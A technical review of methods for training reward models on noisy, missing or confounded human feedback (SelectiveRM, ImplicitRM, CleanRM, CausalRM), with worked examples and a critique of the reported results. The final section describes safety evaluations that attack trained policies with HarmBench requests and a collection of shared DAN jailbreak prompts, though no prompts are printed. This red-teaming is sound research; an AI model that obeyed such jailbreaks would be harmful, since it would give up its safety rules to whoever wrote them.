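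Since nobody knows the true flip rate, the method treats $c$ as a setting to tune. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm if each pair has one right answer that everyone would choose if they made no mistakes. But people often disagree sincerely. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response and every label is correct. The right gap between the scores is then 0.85, but a developer who assumes a 20% flip rate gets a gap of 1.61. With the same assumed rate, the gap grows without limit if 80% or more prefer that response. The preferred response still has the higher score, but the inflated gap gives it too much weight when training uses a KL penalty.

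### Where the flip rates come from

Li and colleagues estimate both rates from the noisy data. They assume that at least one example is certain to be good and at least one is certain to be bad. The share of good labels is then highest for the certainly good example, at $1-a$, and lowest for the certainly bad one, at $b$. So if the predictions of a model fitted to the noisy labels range from 0.1 to 0.8, the estimates are $b = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$.

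These estimates depend on the model's two most extreme predictions, which are often extreme partly by chance. The assumption also fails when people disagree about even the best response. If that response satisfies only 90% of them, the method counts the dissatisfied 10% as labeling errors.

Wrong estimates of the flip rates wouldn't harm the ranking. If the flip rates are constant, an ideal naive model still ranks correctly, and any correction that subtracts one number from every naive prediction and divides the results by a second, positive number keeps their order. For the same reason, correct estimates wouldn't improve the ranking unless the data were too limited for the naive model to get it right.

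A correction can fix a ranking that noise has reversed only if it uses different flip rates for different responses. In the earlier example, labelers mislabel 40% of technical answers and 5% of simple ones, so the shares labeled good are 0.58 and 0.68. Correcting each kind with its own rate gives $(0.58-0.4)/0.2 = 0.9$ and $(0.68-0.05)/0.9 = 0.7$, the true values. Using a flip rate of 20% for both gives 0.63 and 0.80, which keeps the wrong order.

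Researchers can't determine these separate rates from the labels alone. If 58% of technical answers are labeled good, perhaps 90% are good and labelers make many mistakes, or perhaps 58% are good and labelers make none. Researchers therefore add assumptions, for example that similar responses have similar error rates. Pan and colleagues warn that estimating a transition matrix can be unreliable with data as complex as text.

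Other information about the labels, such as who provided each one, can help. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) treats whether each label is correct as a hidden variable. It alternates between estimating how reliable each label is and training the policy with those estimates. It proves that this method can recover annotators' true reliability. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the correction later, to the rewards the policy receives during training. It tests the method with known flip rates and then with rates estimated for an existing reward model.

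### Weighting by the probability of feedback

Now suppose the labels are correct but most responses don't have one. Let $o_i$ be 1 if response $i$ received feedback and 0 if it didn't, and let $e_i$ be its propensity, the probability of feedback. Inverse propensity scoring estimates the average loss over all $n$ responses as

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{o_i}{e_i}\,\ell_i.$$

A response with a propensity of 0.1, meaning a 10% chance of receiving feedback, contributes nothing 90% of the time and ten times its loss the other 10%. On average it contributes its actual loss, so the estimate is unbiased. Every response must have some chance of feedback, because weighting cannot correct for kinds of responses that are never rated.

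Small propensities make the estimate unstable. The variance of a response's contribution is

$$\ell_i^2\,\frac{1-e_i}{e_i},$$

which equals $\ell_i^2$ at a propensity of 0.5, nine times that at 0.1 and 99 times that at 0.01. A few rated responses can then dominate a training batch. Setting a minimum propensity limits the variance but brings back some of the bias.

The weights make the rated responses representative of the whole log, but not of what the trained policy will write. Correcting for this difference would take a further weight of $\pi/D$, the same ratio of policy to data that makes a low MSE uninformative when the policy is far from the data.

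Weighting also helps less often than its derivation suggests. If the chance of feedback depends only on the prompt and response, the ratings a response receives are a fair sample of what people think of it. A sufficiently flexible model would then learn the right score without weights. The weights matter when the model can't fit every kind of response well and has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others.

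Feedback is distorted more seriously when users' opinions affect whether they give it, as in the chatbot conversations where complaints far outnumbered praise. Suppose a response satisfies 60% of users, and 10% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones rate it. Satisfied raters then make up 6% of all users and dissatisfied raters 12%, so only a third of the ratings are positive. Weighting by the response's overall propensity of 0.18 leaves that share unchanged, because every rating gets the same weight. Separate weights for positive and negative ratings would recover the 60%, but those weights can't be determined from the ratings alone.

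### Differences between users

Even complete and accurate ratings can mislead if different users see different responses. Suppose experts and beginners ask a chatbot the same question equally often. The chatbot usually gives experts a short answer and beginners a long one, perhaps because of their earlier messages. Everyone honestly rates the answer they get.

| | Like the short answer | Like the long answer | Get the short answer |
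|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Beginners | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| **Share of positive ratings in the log** | 85% | 62% | |
| **Share if both groups got each answer equally often** | 65% | 70% | |

The short answer has much better ratings in the log because it mostly went to experts, who are easier to please. A reward model given only the question and the answer would score the short one higher, although the long one would satisfy more people. The user's expertise is a confounder because it affects both which answer the user gets and how the user rates it. Correcting for flip rates or feedback propensities does not remove this bias.

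If the log records expertise, the developer can compare the answers within each expertise group and average over the groups, as long as each group sometimes gets each answer. Otherwise, the developer can remove the confounding by showing answers at random, so that expertise has no effect on who gets which answer. Even with random assignment, the reward model predicts average opinion, which can be wrong for one of the groups.

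Some methods allow for a limited amount of hidden confounding. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one that limits how far the true propensity can be from the estimated one, then trains the model on the worst propensities within that limit. How well this protects against confounding depends on the chosen limit, which the data can't confirm.

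### Doubly robust estimation

Inverse propensity scoring ignores every response without feedback. Doubly robust estimation uses a second model to guess the loss $m_i$ on each response, and uses the rated responses to correct the guesses:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[m_i + \frac{o_i}{\hat e_i}\,(\ell_i - m_i)\Big].$$

Here $\hat e_i$ is the estimated propensity and $e_i$ the true one. Since $o_i$ averages $e_i$, the average error for a response is

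$$\Big(1-\frac{e_i}{\hat e_i}\Big)(m_i-\ell_i).$$

This is zero if either the propensity or the guess is right, which is why the estimate is called doubly robust. Otherwise the two errors multiply. Suppose the true loss is 0.4, the guess is 0.3, the true propensity is 0.1 and the estimated propensity is 0.125. Inverse propensity scoring then gives 0.32 on average, and the doubly robust estimate gives 0.38. The doubly robust estimate also has 16 times less variance from missing feedback, because that variance is proportional to $(\ell_i - m_i)^2$ instead of $\ell_i^2$.

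A doubly robust method can still fail if the assumptions behind its estimates are wrong. If people's opinions affect whether they give feedback, both the guesses and the propensities can be wrong, because the second model learns from the same unrepresentative ratings.

### Combining the two corrections in CausalRM

Feedback from ordinary users can be both noisy and incomplete. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (2026), train reward models on such feedback, as an alternative to paying annotators, by combining a noise-aware loss with propensity weights. Li and colleagues, whose paper has authors in common with *CausalRM*, had already worked out such a combination for recommender systems. They put the corrected loss into the weighted average:

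$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{o_i}{\hat e_i}\,\tilde\ell(\hat r_i, r_i).$$

Averaging over who gives feedback removes the weights, and averaging over the label flips turns $\tilde\ell$ into the clean loss. The proof requires correct propensities and flip rates, and it assumes that a flip is equally likely whether or not a user gives feedback. The doubly robust version needs accurate flip rates and either accurate propensities or accurate guesses.

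Li and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to predict which items receive ratings. They then alternate between training the main model on the combined loss and training the model that estimates missing losses. In each round, they update the flip rates using the examples with the highest and lowest predictions.

To test the estimates, they simulated feedback from a public movie-rating dataset. They flipped 20% of good labels and 10% of bad ones, and added errors to the propensities. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true loss for a set of predictions that were far too high for some of the worst movies.

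| | No noise correction | Estimated flip rates | True flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 24.1% | 16.1% | 6.7% |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| Doubly robust | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.3% |

The two corrections work best together, but the best method's error rises from 1.3% to 9.0% when the flip rates have to be estimated. The simulated noise also fits the method's assumption that the same two flip rates apply to every movie. In real feedback, the rates may vary between items, and then correcting with even the true average rates would leave some bias.

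### Learning from positives only

A log of copied responses contains no reliable negative examples, so a method can't simply reweight the ratings. Wang and colleagues note in the ImplicitRM paper that the usual debiasing methods need both positive and negative feedback. To use these methods as baselines, the team had to count uncopied responses as bad.

Positive-unlabeled learning avoids the need for negatives. Let $s$ be the share of all responses that are good. Treating every response as bad would give an average loss of

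$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(\hat r,0)] = s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(\hat r,0)] + (1-s)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(\hat r,0)].$$

Rearranging this gives the loss on the bad responses without identifying any of them. The clean loss is therefore

$$s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(\hat r,1)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(\hat r,0)] - s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(\hat r,0)].$$

The last two terms together estimate the loss on bad responses, which can't be negative. On a finite dataset, though, a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by memorizing the known positives. NNPU, one of the ImplicitRM baselines, prevents this.

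The formula requires the value of $s$ and a fair sample of good responses. Copied responses are a fair sample only if every good response has the same propensity to be copied. In the earlier example, response A satisfies 80% of users and 25% of those copy it, while response B satisfies 40% and 90% of those copy it. If both are equally common, A accounts for 67% of satisfied users but only 36% of copies. Even with the correct $s$ of 0.6, the method scores A at 0.43 and B at 0.77, so it gets the average right but wrongly ranks B above A.

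If the propensities are correct, dividing each copying rate by its propensity solves the problem, giving $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$ for A and $0.36/0.9 = 0.4$ for B. The correction for known flips gives the same result when bad responses never receive a good label and a share $1-e$ of good responses receive a bad one.

### How ImplicitRM divides responses into four groups

ImplicitRM tries to learn the propensities from the same log. It trains two small networks on a frozen language model's representation of each prompt and response. One predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the user is satisfied, and the other predicts the probability $\hat t$ that the user is one who acts. Each training round has four steps:

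1. Calculate $\hat p$ and $\hat t$ for every response in the batch.
2. Estimate which of four groups each case belongs to: satisfied or dissatisfied, and acting or not acting. A copy means that the user was satisfied and acted. If there is no copy, the three remaining groups have the probabilities below.
3. Hold these probabilities fixed. Train the first network to predict the total probability of the two satisfied groups, and the second to predict that of the two acting groups.
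4. Repeat with the updated networks.

$$\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat p\,\hat t}\ \text{(satisfied, not acting)}, \qquad \frac{(1-\hat p)\,\hat t}{1-\hat p\,\hat t}\ \text{(dissatisfied, acting)}, \qquad \frac{(1-\hat p)(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat p\,\hat t}\ \text{(neither)}.$$

(The actual method adds a small constant to each to keep the calculation stable.) For response A, the correct values are $\hat p = 0.8$ and $\hat t = 0.25$. An uncopied A has a 75% chance of having satisfied its user, so it counts as three-quarters of a good response and a quarter of a bad one. Including the 20% of cases where A was copied, the average target is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$, so the prediction does not change.

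Wang and colleagues prove that the loss for the first network is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are the true ones. They also assume that, given the text, satisfaction doesn't affect whether a user acts. This assumption matters little, because a dissatisfied user leaves no copy either way. They acknowledge a further assumption, that a copy always means the user was satisfied, which accidental clicks would violate.

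The condition about the group probabilities is far more demanding, because it requires the method to have already solved the problem. The log records only how often users copy a response, which is the product of satisfaction and propensity. For response A, $\hat p = 0.25$ and $\hat t = 0.8$ fit the 20% copying rate as well as the correct values do. The updates also leave them unchanged, because the average target equals $\hat p$ whenever $\hat p\,\hat t$ matches the copying rate. The method also treats the two networks symmetrically, so swapping them would fit the log equally well, and the loss doesn't determine which one represents satisfaction.

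The result of training therefore depends on other things, such as the networks' starting values and which patterns they learn most easily. If each response has its own $\hat p$ and $\hat t$, and all start at 0.5, repeating the updates takes both values to the square root of the copying rate, which is 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B.

| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Added MSE | Preferred response |
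|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share of satisfied users | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | A |
| Naive baseline | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.181 | B |
| Positive-unlabeled learning with the correct $s$ | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.138 | B |
| ImplicitRM's updates, starting from 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.082 | B |
| Known propensities | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | A |

The ImplicitRM updates reduce the added MSE by more than half, but a policy trained on the scores would still learn to favor the wrong response. Real networks generalize across responses, so their results could be better or worse. Using outside information would be a safer way to separate satisfaction from propensity. For example, a developer could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, or give the propensity network only a response's format if format alone affected copying.

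### Leaving out suspect labels

Sample selection removes examples whose labels are likely to be wrong, rather than correcting the loss. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so examples with wrong labels tend to have high losses early in training. The most common approach drops the examples with the highest losses. In Co-teaching, one of the SelectiveRM baselines, two networks select examples for each other, which makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

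The approach doesn't need a flip rate for each response, but it can't distinguish an error from a minority opinion. If 70% of the responses of some kind are good and every label is correct, dropping the 20% of labels with the highest loss removes two-thirds of the "bad" labels and raises the apparent share of good responses to 87.5%.

SelectiveRM also considers whether a label agrees with the predictions for similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. Here the two collections are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions:

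1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector $z_i$, so that similar texts have nearby vectors.
2. The reward model predicts a score $\hat r_i$ for each response.
3. The cost of matching label $i$ with prediction $j$ is $C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
4. A solver finds the matching with the lowest total cost, but matches only a share $\kappa$ of the labels. The rest stay unmatched.
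5. The reward model takes a training step on the matched pairs only, and the process repeats.

The solver chooses amounts $T_{ij} \ge 0$ to minimize $\sum_{ij} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$. With $N$ responses, the amounts for each label and for each prediction can total at most $1/N$, and all the amounts must add up to $\kappa$. The training loss is $\sum_{ij} T_{ij}\,\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$. With $\kappa = 1$, the solver would have to match every label, including the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues recommend setting $\kappa$ to about 1 minus the noise rate, so their method still requires an estimate of the overall noise rate.

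The scale of the vectors determines how much the similarity of the texts matters. If every distance between two different responses is larger than the highest possible loss, SelectiveRM matches labels only with the predictions for their own responses, which is the same as dropping the examples with the highest losses. When distances are smaller, it can match a label with the prediction for a similar response instead.

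SelectiveRM works best when all the responses in a neighborhood deserve the same label. The majority label is then correct as long as errors are in the minority, even if some neighborhoods have more errors than others. The method can fail when good and bad responses look alike. In the earlier example, 100 technical and 100 simple answers have naive scores of 0.58 and 0.68. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the method drops 40 labels. If texts of the same kind are close together and the two kinds are far apart, it first drops the labels that fit worst with their neighbors, which are the 32 "bad" labels on simple answers, and then 8 "bad" labels on technical answers. All the remaining labels on simple answers are "good", compared with 63% on technical answers, so the simple answers' undeserved lead grows from 10 percentage points to 37. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors resembling a systematic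 pattern could defeat their method.

They also prove a bound on the loss against the true labels. For the set $S$ of responses whose labels the solver keeps,

$$L_{\text{true}}(S) \le W_\kappa + \Omega(S),$$

where $W_\kappa$ is the cost of the best matching and $\Omega(S)$ is the highest possible loss multiplied by the error rate among the kept labels. The proof splits the loss between a prediction and the true label into three steps: to the prediction for the matched response, then to the recorded label, then to the true label. It therefore requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Squared error doesn't. Going from 0 to 1 costs 1 directly, but only 0.25 + 0.25 by way of 0.5. Cross-entropy doesn't qualify either, whereas absolute error does.

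The proof also assumes that similar texts have similar true rewards and similar predictions. This can fail in math, where changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong while barely moving its vector. The proof also uses an unsquared distance with a weight that depends on how fast rewards can change, so the bound doesn't apply directly to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes.

Even where these conditions hold, the bound covers only the responses in $S$. Pan and colleagues argue that the kept labels contain far fewer errors than the full dataset, because wrong labels tend to be harder to match, but they don't prove it. If the solver drops mostly correct labels on unusual responses, the bound can be low while the reward model is badly wrong about those responses, and a policy may learn to produce more of them.

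## How much do the corrections lower prediction error?

On test sets with clean labels, SelectiveRM lowers the naive baseline's MSE by 11% to 36%, and ImplicitRM lowers it by 22% to 53%. These reductions don't show that the corrected models rank responses better. In the SelectiveRM experiments, stretching all the naive model's scores by a constant factor would have lowered the MSE about as much or more, without changing the order of any two responses. In a later experiment, where the noise depends on the response, the corrections do more than stretch the scores.

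### The main comparisons

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with the naive baseline and 15 other methods on labels with a 20% flip rate. Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with the naive baseline and 14 other methods on simulated copying data. Within each comparison, every method trains the same small network (hidden layers of 256 and 64 units) on the output of the same frozen reward model. The table shows MSE, with R² in brackets. The best rival is the one with the lowest MSE on each dataset.

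| Corruption | Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Naive | 0.083 (0.087) | 0.120 (0.395) | 0.089 (0.642) |
| | Best rival | 0.066 (0.275) | 0.108 (0.456) | 0.062 (0.752) |
| | SelectiveRM | 0.063 (0.308) | 0.107 (0.461) | 0.057 (0.772) |
| Hidden positives | Naive | 0.191 (0.118) | 0.179 (0.146) | 0.111 (0.554) |
| | Best rival | 0.156 (0.279) | 0.110 (0.475) | 0.061 (0.754) |
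| | ImplicitRM | 0.149 (0.311) | 0.100 (0.521) | 0.053 (0.787) |

SelectiveRM and ImplicitRM beat their best rivals by small margins, with SelectiveRM ahead by only 0.001 on UltraFeedback. Neither paper reports repeated runs, so margins this small might disappear with a different random seed. The improvements over the naive baseline are much larger, and they also appear on PKU-SafeRLHF with six other frozen models for SelectiveRM and five for ImplicitRM.

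The two papers' MSEs on HelpSteer aren't comparable because their test sets have different label proportions. Inferring from MSE and R², the less common label makes up about 10% of the first paper's test set and 32% of the second's. Always predicting the average would give an MSE of 0.091 in the first paper and 0.216 in the second, so both naive models are only slightly better than a constant prediction. R² adjusts for this difference, and on HelpSteer it is almost the same for SelectiveRM (0.308) and ImplicitRM (0.311). For the other two datasets, the inferred proportions are similar in both papers, with the less common label at 27% and 30% on UltraFeedback and close to half on PKU-SafeRLHF.

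### Why MAE and MSE disagree

MAE is a poor metric for these datasets. In the SelectiveRM comparison on HelpSteer, always predicting the more common label would give an MAE of about 0.10. Only SelectiveRM (0.087) and a rival method, ILDE (0.077), do better. In the ImplicitRM comparison, the same rule would give an MAE of 0.32 on HelpSteer, better than the naive baseline and 10 of the 14 rivals.

Comparing MAE with MSE does show whether a model's predictions are too cautious or too extreme. If a response is good with probability $p$ and the model predicts exactly $p$, the expected absolute error is $2p(1-p)$ and the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. A reward model whose predictions match the true rates therefore has an MAE of twice its MSE. If it predicts $q$ instead,

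$$\mathrm{MAE} - 2\,\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)(1-2q)\big].$$

This is positive when predictions are too close to 0.5 and negative when they are too close to 0 or 1, so a ratio of MAE to MSE below 2 is a sign of overconfidence.

| Dataset | Method | MAE | RMSE | MAE divided by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Naive | 0.391 | 0.437 | 2.05 |
| | Inverse propensity scoring | 0.379 | 0.452 | 1.86 |
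| | SelectMix | 0.262 | 0.395 | 1.68 |
| | ImplicitRM | 0.292 | 0.386 | 1.96 |
| UltraFeedback | SelectMix | 0.168 | 0.332 | 1.53 |
| | ImplicitRM | 0.196 | 0.317 | 1.95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Naive | 0.289 | 0.333 | 2.60 |
| | Doubly robust | 0.187 | 0.352 | 1.51 |
| | ImplicitRM | 0.105 | 0.229 | 2.00 |

On HelpSteer, inverse propensity scoring has a lower MAE than the naive baseline but a higher RMSE. The same is true of the doubly robust method on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both methods make more extreme predictions, which lowers MAE but raises RMSE.

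ImplicitRM has the lowest RMSE on every dataset, but four other methods have a lower MAE on HelpSteer and two have a lower MAE on UltraFeedback. All of them have ratios below 1.75, so their advantage comes at least partly from overconfidence. SelectMix, which trains on mixtures of examples, has the lowest MAE on both datasets. ImplicitRM's ratios are close to 2, as accurate probabilities would produce. A ratio of 2 doesn't prove accuracy, though, because overly cautious predictions can offset overly extreme ones. This probably explains the naive model's ratio of 2.05 on HelpSteer.

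SelectiveRM's ratios are only 1.3 to 1.4. It cuts the naive baseline's MAE by 54% to 73%. One would expect a method that drops minority labels to be overconfident, and overconfidence makes the improvement in MAE look better than the improvement in MSE.

CausalRM, by Wang and colleagues, corrects for both noisy and missing feedback. Its MAE is 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF, according to an online list of benchmark results. Without the matching MSEs or a naive baseline, these figures don't show how much the method helps.

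Some of the ImplicitRM paper's figures must also be wrong. MSE divided by $1-R^2$ equals the variance of the test labels, so it should be the same for every model on a dataset. The results for inverse propensity scoring on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are inconsistent with this, as are those for the LLaMA2 models and one of the Qwen3 results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reported RMSE for inverse propensity scoring implies an R² of about 0.70, but the paper gives 0.59.

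### How much of the gain is rescaling?

Flipping 20% of labels at random pulls an ideal naive model's scores toward 0.5. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this by stretching every score $s$ away from 0.5:

$$s' = 0.5 + k\,(s - 0.5), \qquad k = \frac{1}{1 - 2\times 0.2} \approx 1.67.$$

The published results are enough to calculate what this would do to the MSE. If a score between 0 and 1 misses its label by $d$, the stretched score misses it by $0.5 - k(0.5-d)$, where a negative value means that the score overshoots. Squaring this and averaging over the test set gives

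$$\mathrm{MSE}_k = \tfrac14 - k\big(\tfrac12 - \mathrm{MAE}\big) + k^2\big(\mathrm{MSE} - \mathrm{MAE} + \tfrac14\big).$$

| MSE with 20% of labels flipped | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Naive, stretched (calculated) | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.055 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The stretched naive model has a clearly lower MSE than SelectiveRM on two datasets, and the two are equal within rounding error on PKU-SafeRLHF. With the six other frozen models, the stretched naive model's calculated MSE is lower in every case, ranging from 0.047 to 0.057 compared with 0.056 to 0.068 for SelectiveRM. Stretching or shrinking SelectiveRM's scores by the optimal factor would lower its MSE to 0.061, 0.101 and 0.055 on the three datasets, which still doesn't beat the stretched naive model.

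This comparison doesn't give the naive model an unfair advantage, because stretching requires the flip rate and SelectiveRM also needs an estimate of it to decide how many labels to drop. The experiments therefore give no evidence that SelectiveRM orders more responses correctly than the naive baseline. Pan and colleagues report no ranking metric, such as pairwise accuracy, that could show whether it does.

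The factors that would minimize the naive model's MSE on the three datasets are 1.61, 1.68 and 1.72, all close to the 1.67 expected under uniform flipping. This agreement suggests that the noise the team simulated did not vary much between responses.

Forward correction, which builds the flip rates into training, barely improves on the naive baseline in the SelectiveRM comparison, with MSEs of 0.080, 0.117 and 0.083, although it should achieve roughly what stretching does. Its estimates of the flip rates may have been poor. Another possible cause is the corrupted validation data. Scores pulled toward 0.5 have a lower error on flipped labels than the true probabilities do, so choosing a model by its ordinary validation error would favor one that hadn't fully corrected for the noise.

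### Noise that depends on the response

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on the same three datasets. They trained a reward model on clean labels and used its prediction for each response to set the probability that the response's label would be flipped. They also set aside 5% of the clean training labels to help with the correction.

CleanRM trains a small network to estimate two flip rates for each response, one for good labels and one for bad. It corrects the noisy labels with these rates, uses optimal transport to compare the corrected labels with the clean labels of similar responses, and adjusts the rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with the standard corrected loss for known flip rates.

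| MSE with response-dependent noise | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average (calculated) | 0.090 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| Naive | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| Naive, with the best possible stretch (calculated) | 0.107 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

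On HelpSteer, the naive model predicts worse than a constant would (R² of −0.187), and stretching its scores around 0.5 by any amount would not help. On UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, using a single flip rate helps about as much as stretching the naive scores would. SelectiveRM and the full version of CleanRM do clearly better on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer, which suggests that they correct errors specific to certain responses. This is better evidence for SelectiveRM than the results in its own paper, but it is still indirect, because other adjustments that keep the order of the responses, such as lowering every score, might also reduce the naive model's error.

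CleanRM has the lowest MSE of the 22 methods on all three datasets, but it doesn't have the lowest MAE on any of them. On HelpSteer its MAE is 0.163. Another method, NDX, has a lower MAE there (0.076) but a higher MSE (0.067). NDX's ratio of MAE to MSE is 1.1, which is a sign of strong overconfidence.

This experiment lacks an important baseline, a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. Going by the dataset sizes in the SelectiveRM paper, that would be about 1,400 labels for HelpSteer and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. This may be enough to train a small network on top of an existing reward model, so it is unclear how much CleanRM gains from the noisy labels. The simulated noise may also be unusually easy to learn, because it follows the predictions of a reward model trained on the same data. Real labelers' mistakes could depend on things that such a model doesn't capture, like whether they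 checked a calculation.

### What the ablations show

SelectiveRM's two main ideas are to drop suspect labels and to compare the texts of responses. Pan and colleagues ran an ablation, removing these ideas separately and together to see how much each contributes.

| Version of SelectiveRM | HelpSteer MSE | UltraFeedback MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither idea | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
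| Text comparison only | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Dropping labels only | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Both | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Taken at face value, dropping labels provides 84% to 90% of the total improvement over the naive baseline. But the versions without text comparison shouldn't work as the paper describes them. The method can match any label with any prediction, and only the distance between texts connects a label to its own response. Without that distance, the solver matches "good" labels with whichever predictions are already high, so the model can't learn which responses are good. The CleanRM paper also warns that matching labels alone can pair texts with unrelated meanings. Since these versions reach an R² of up to 0.75, the code must have kept some other link between labels and responses.

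The ImplicitRM ablation has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues tested one version that froze the network that estimates propensity and another that assumed there were no hidden positives. The second version counts every uncopied response fully as bad, so its reward model loss is exactly the naive loss. It should therefore perform like the naive baseline, apart from differences in tuning and chance, but its R² on UltraFeedback is 0.446, compared with 0.146 for the naive baseline and 0.521 for the full method.

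The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which version is which. If the table is right, the figure is 0.395. Either way, 40% to 80% of ImplicitRM's improvement in R², depending on the dataset, seems to come from something other than its correction for hidden positives. One possible source is tuning. On HelpSteer, ImplicitRM worked best with a very low learning rate, and the naive baseline might also have improved with a different learning rate.

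### Changing the amount of corruption

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of good responses that show a copy. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² exceeded the naive baseline's by about 0.65 when 10% of good responses showed a copy, and by about 0.10 when 90% did. The size of the improvement in the main comparison therefore depends heavily on the copy rate chosen for the simulation.

Uniform shrinkage would produce much of this pattern. If 30% of the UltraFeedback responses are good, and ImplicitRM fully corrects the shrinkage while keeping the same MSE as in the main comparison, an ideal naive model's R² would be 0.77 lower than ImplicitRM's at a copying rate of 10%, but 0.01 lower at 90%. Shrinkage can therefore explain the large gap when copies are rare, but not the 0.10 gap that remains when the naive baseline has nearly all the correct labels. That remaining gap is another sign that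 the two models differed in more than the correction.

SelectiveRM's error changes little with the flip rate. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% increases its MSE from 0.056 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.104 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.052 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but they don't report the naive baseline's results at the lower rates.

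A reward model trained on clean labels would show how much error remains without corruption. Neither the SelectiveRM paper nor the ImplicitRM paper reports one, and the CleanRM paper trains one to simulate noise but leaves it out of the main comparison. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM's R² is only 0.376 even at a flip rate of 5%. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the limits of the frozen model and from ratings that are hard to predict, and correcting for flipped labels can't fix either problem.

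## Do the corrected reward models train better policies?

The teams that developed SelectiveRM, ImplicitRM and CleanRM found that policies trained with corrected reward models gave fewer harmful responses than policies trained with the naive baseline. But the safety gains were often not proportional to the reductions in MSE, and the tests counted every refusal as a success. Other researchers have found that corrections can also make responses more appealing to a judge, even when all labels flip at the same rate.

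### Twenty steps of safety training

SelectiveRM corrects for flipped labels and ImplicitRM for missing ones, but Pan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues test the resulting policies in nearly the same way:

1. Train several reward models on corrupted labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, where a good response is a harmless one.
2. Use each reward model to train a copy of the same policy with GRPO. Training lasts 20 steps, with a batch size of 256, four responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001.
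3. Give the trained policies harmful requests, many of them inside "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to talk a model out of its safety rules.
4. Have a DeepSeek language model judge each response as safe (1) or unsafe (0), and report the average as the safety score.

Both teams use 2,000 test cases from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Pan and colleagues add the toxicity questions from a benchmark called FFT and a collection of 1,405 jailbreaks called DAN, which people had shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord. Wang and colleagues add the benchmarks StrongReject and WildGuardMix. (Pan and colleagues describe labeling ratings above the median as good. For severity of harm this would reward the worst responses, so they presumably reversed that scale.)

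GRPO's normalization removes any uniform shrinkage of the scores, so a naive reward model whose only fault is that it shrinks scores uniformly should train as good a policy as a corrected one. A reward model affects training through its ranking of the four responses to a prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

### A large cut in error and a small gain in safety

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with the naive baseline and two other methods: CSGN, which models how the noisy labels arose, and ILDE, which smooths the labels.

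| Reward model | MSE | HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B | FFT, Qwen2.5-7B | DAN, Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench, LLaMA2-7B | FFT, LLaMA2-7B | DAN, LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.089 | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| CSGN | 0.065 | 0.730 | 0.219 | 0.668 | 0.957 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
| ILDE | 0.062 | 0.740 | 0.255 | 0.671 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.786 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.057 | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

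In all six comparisons, the reward model with the lower MSE trained the safer policy. CSGN had a lower MAE than ILDE (0.155 versus 0.190), but ILDE's policy was safer every time.

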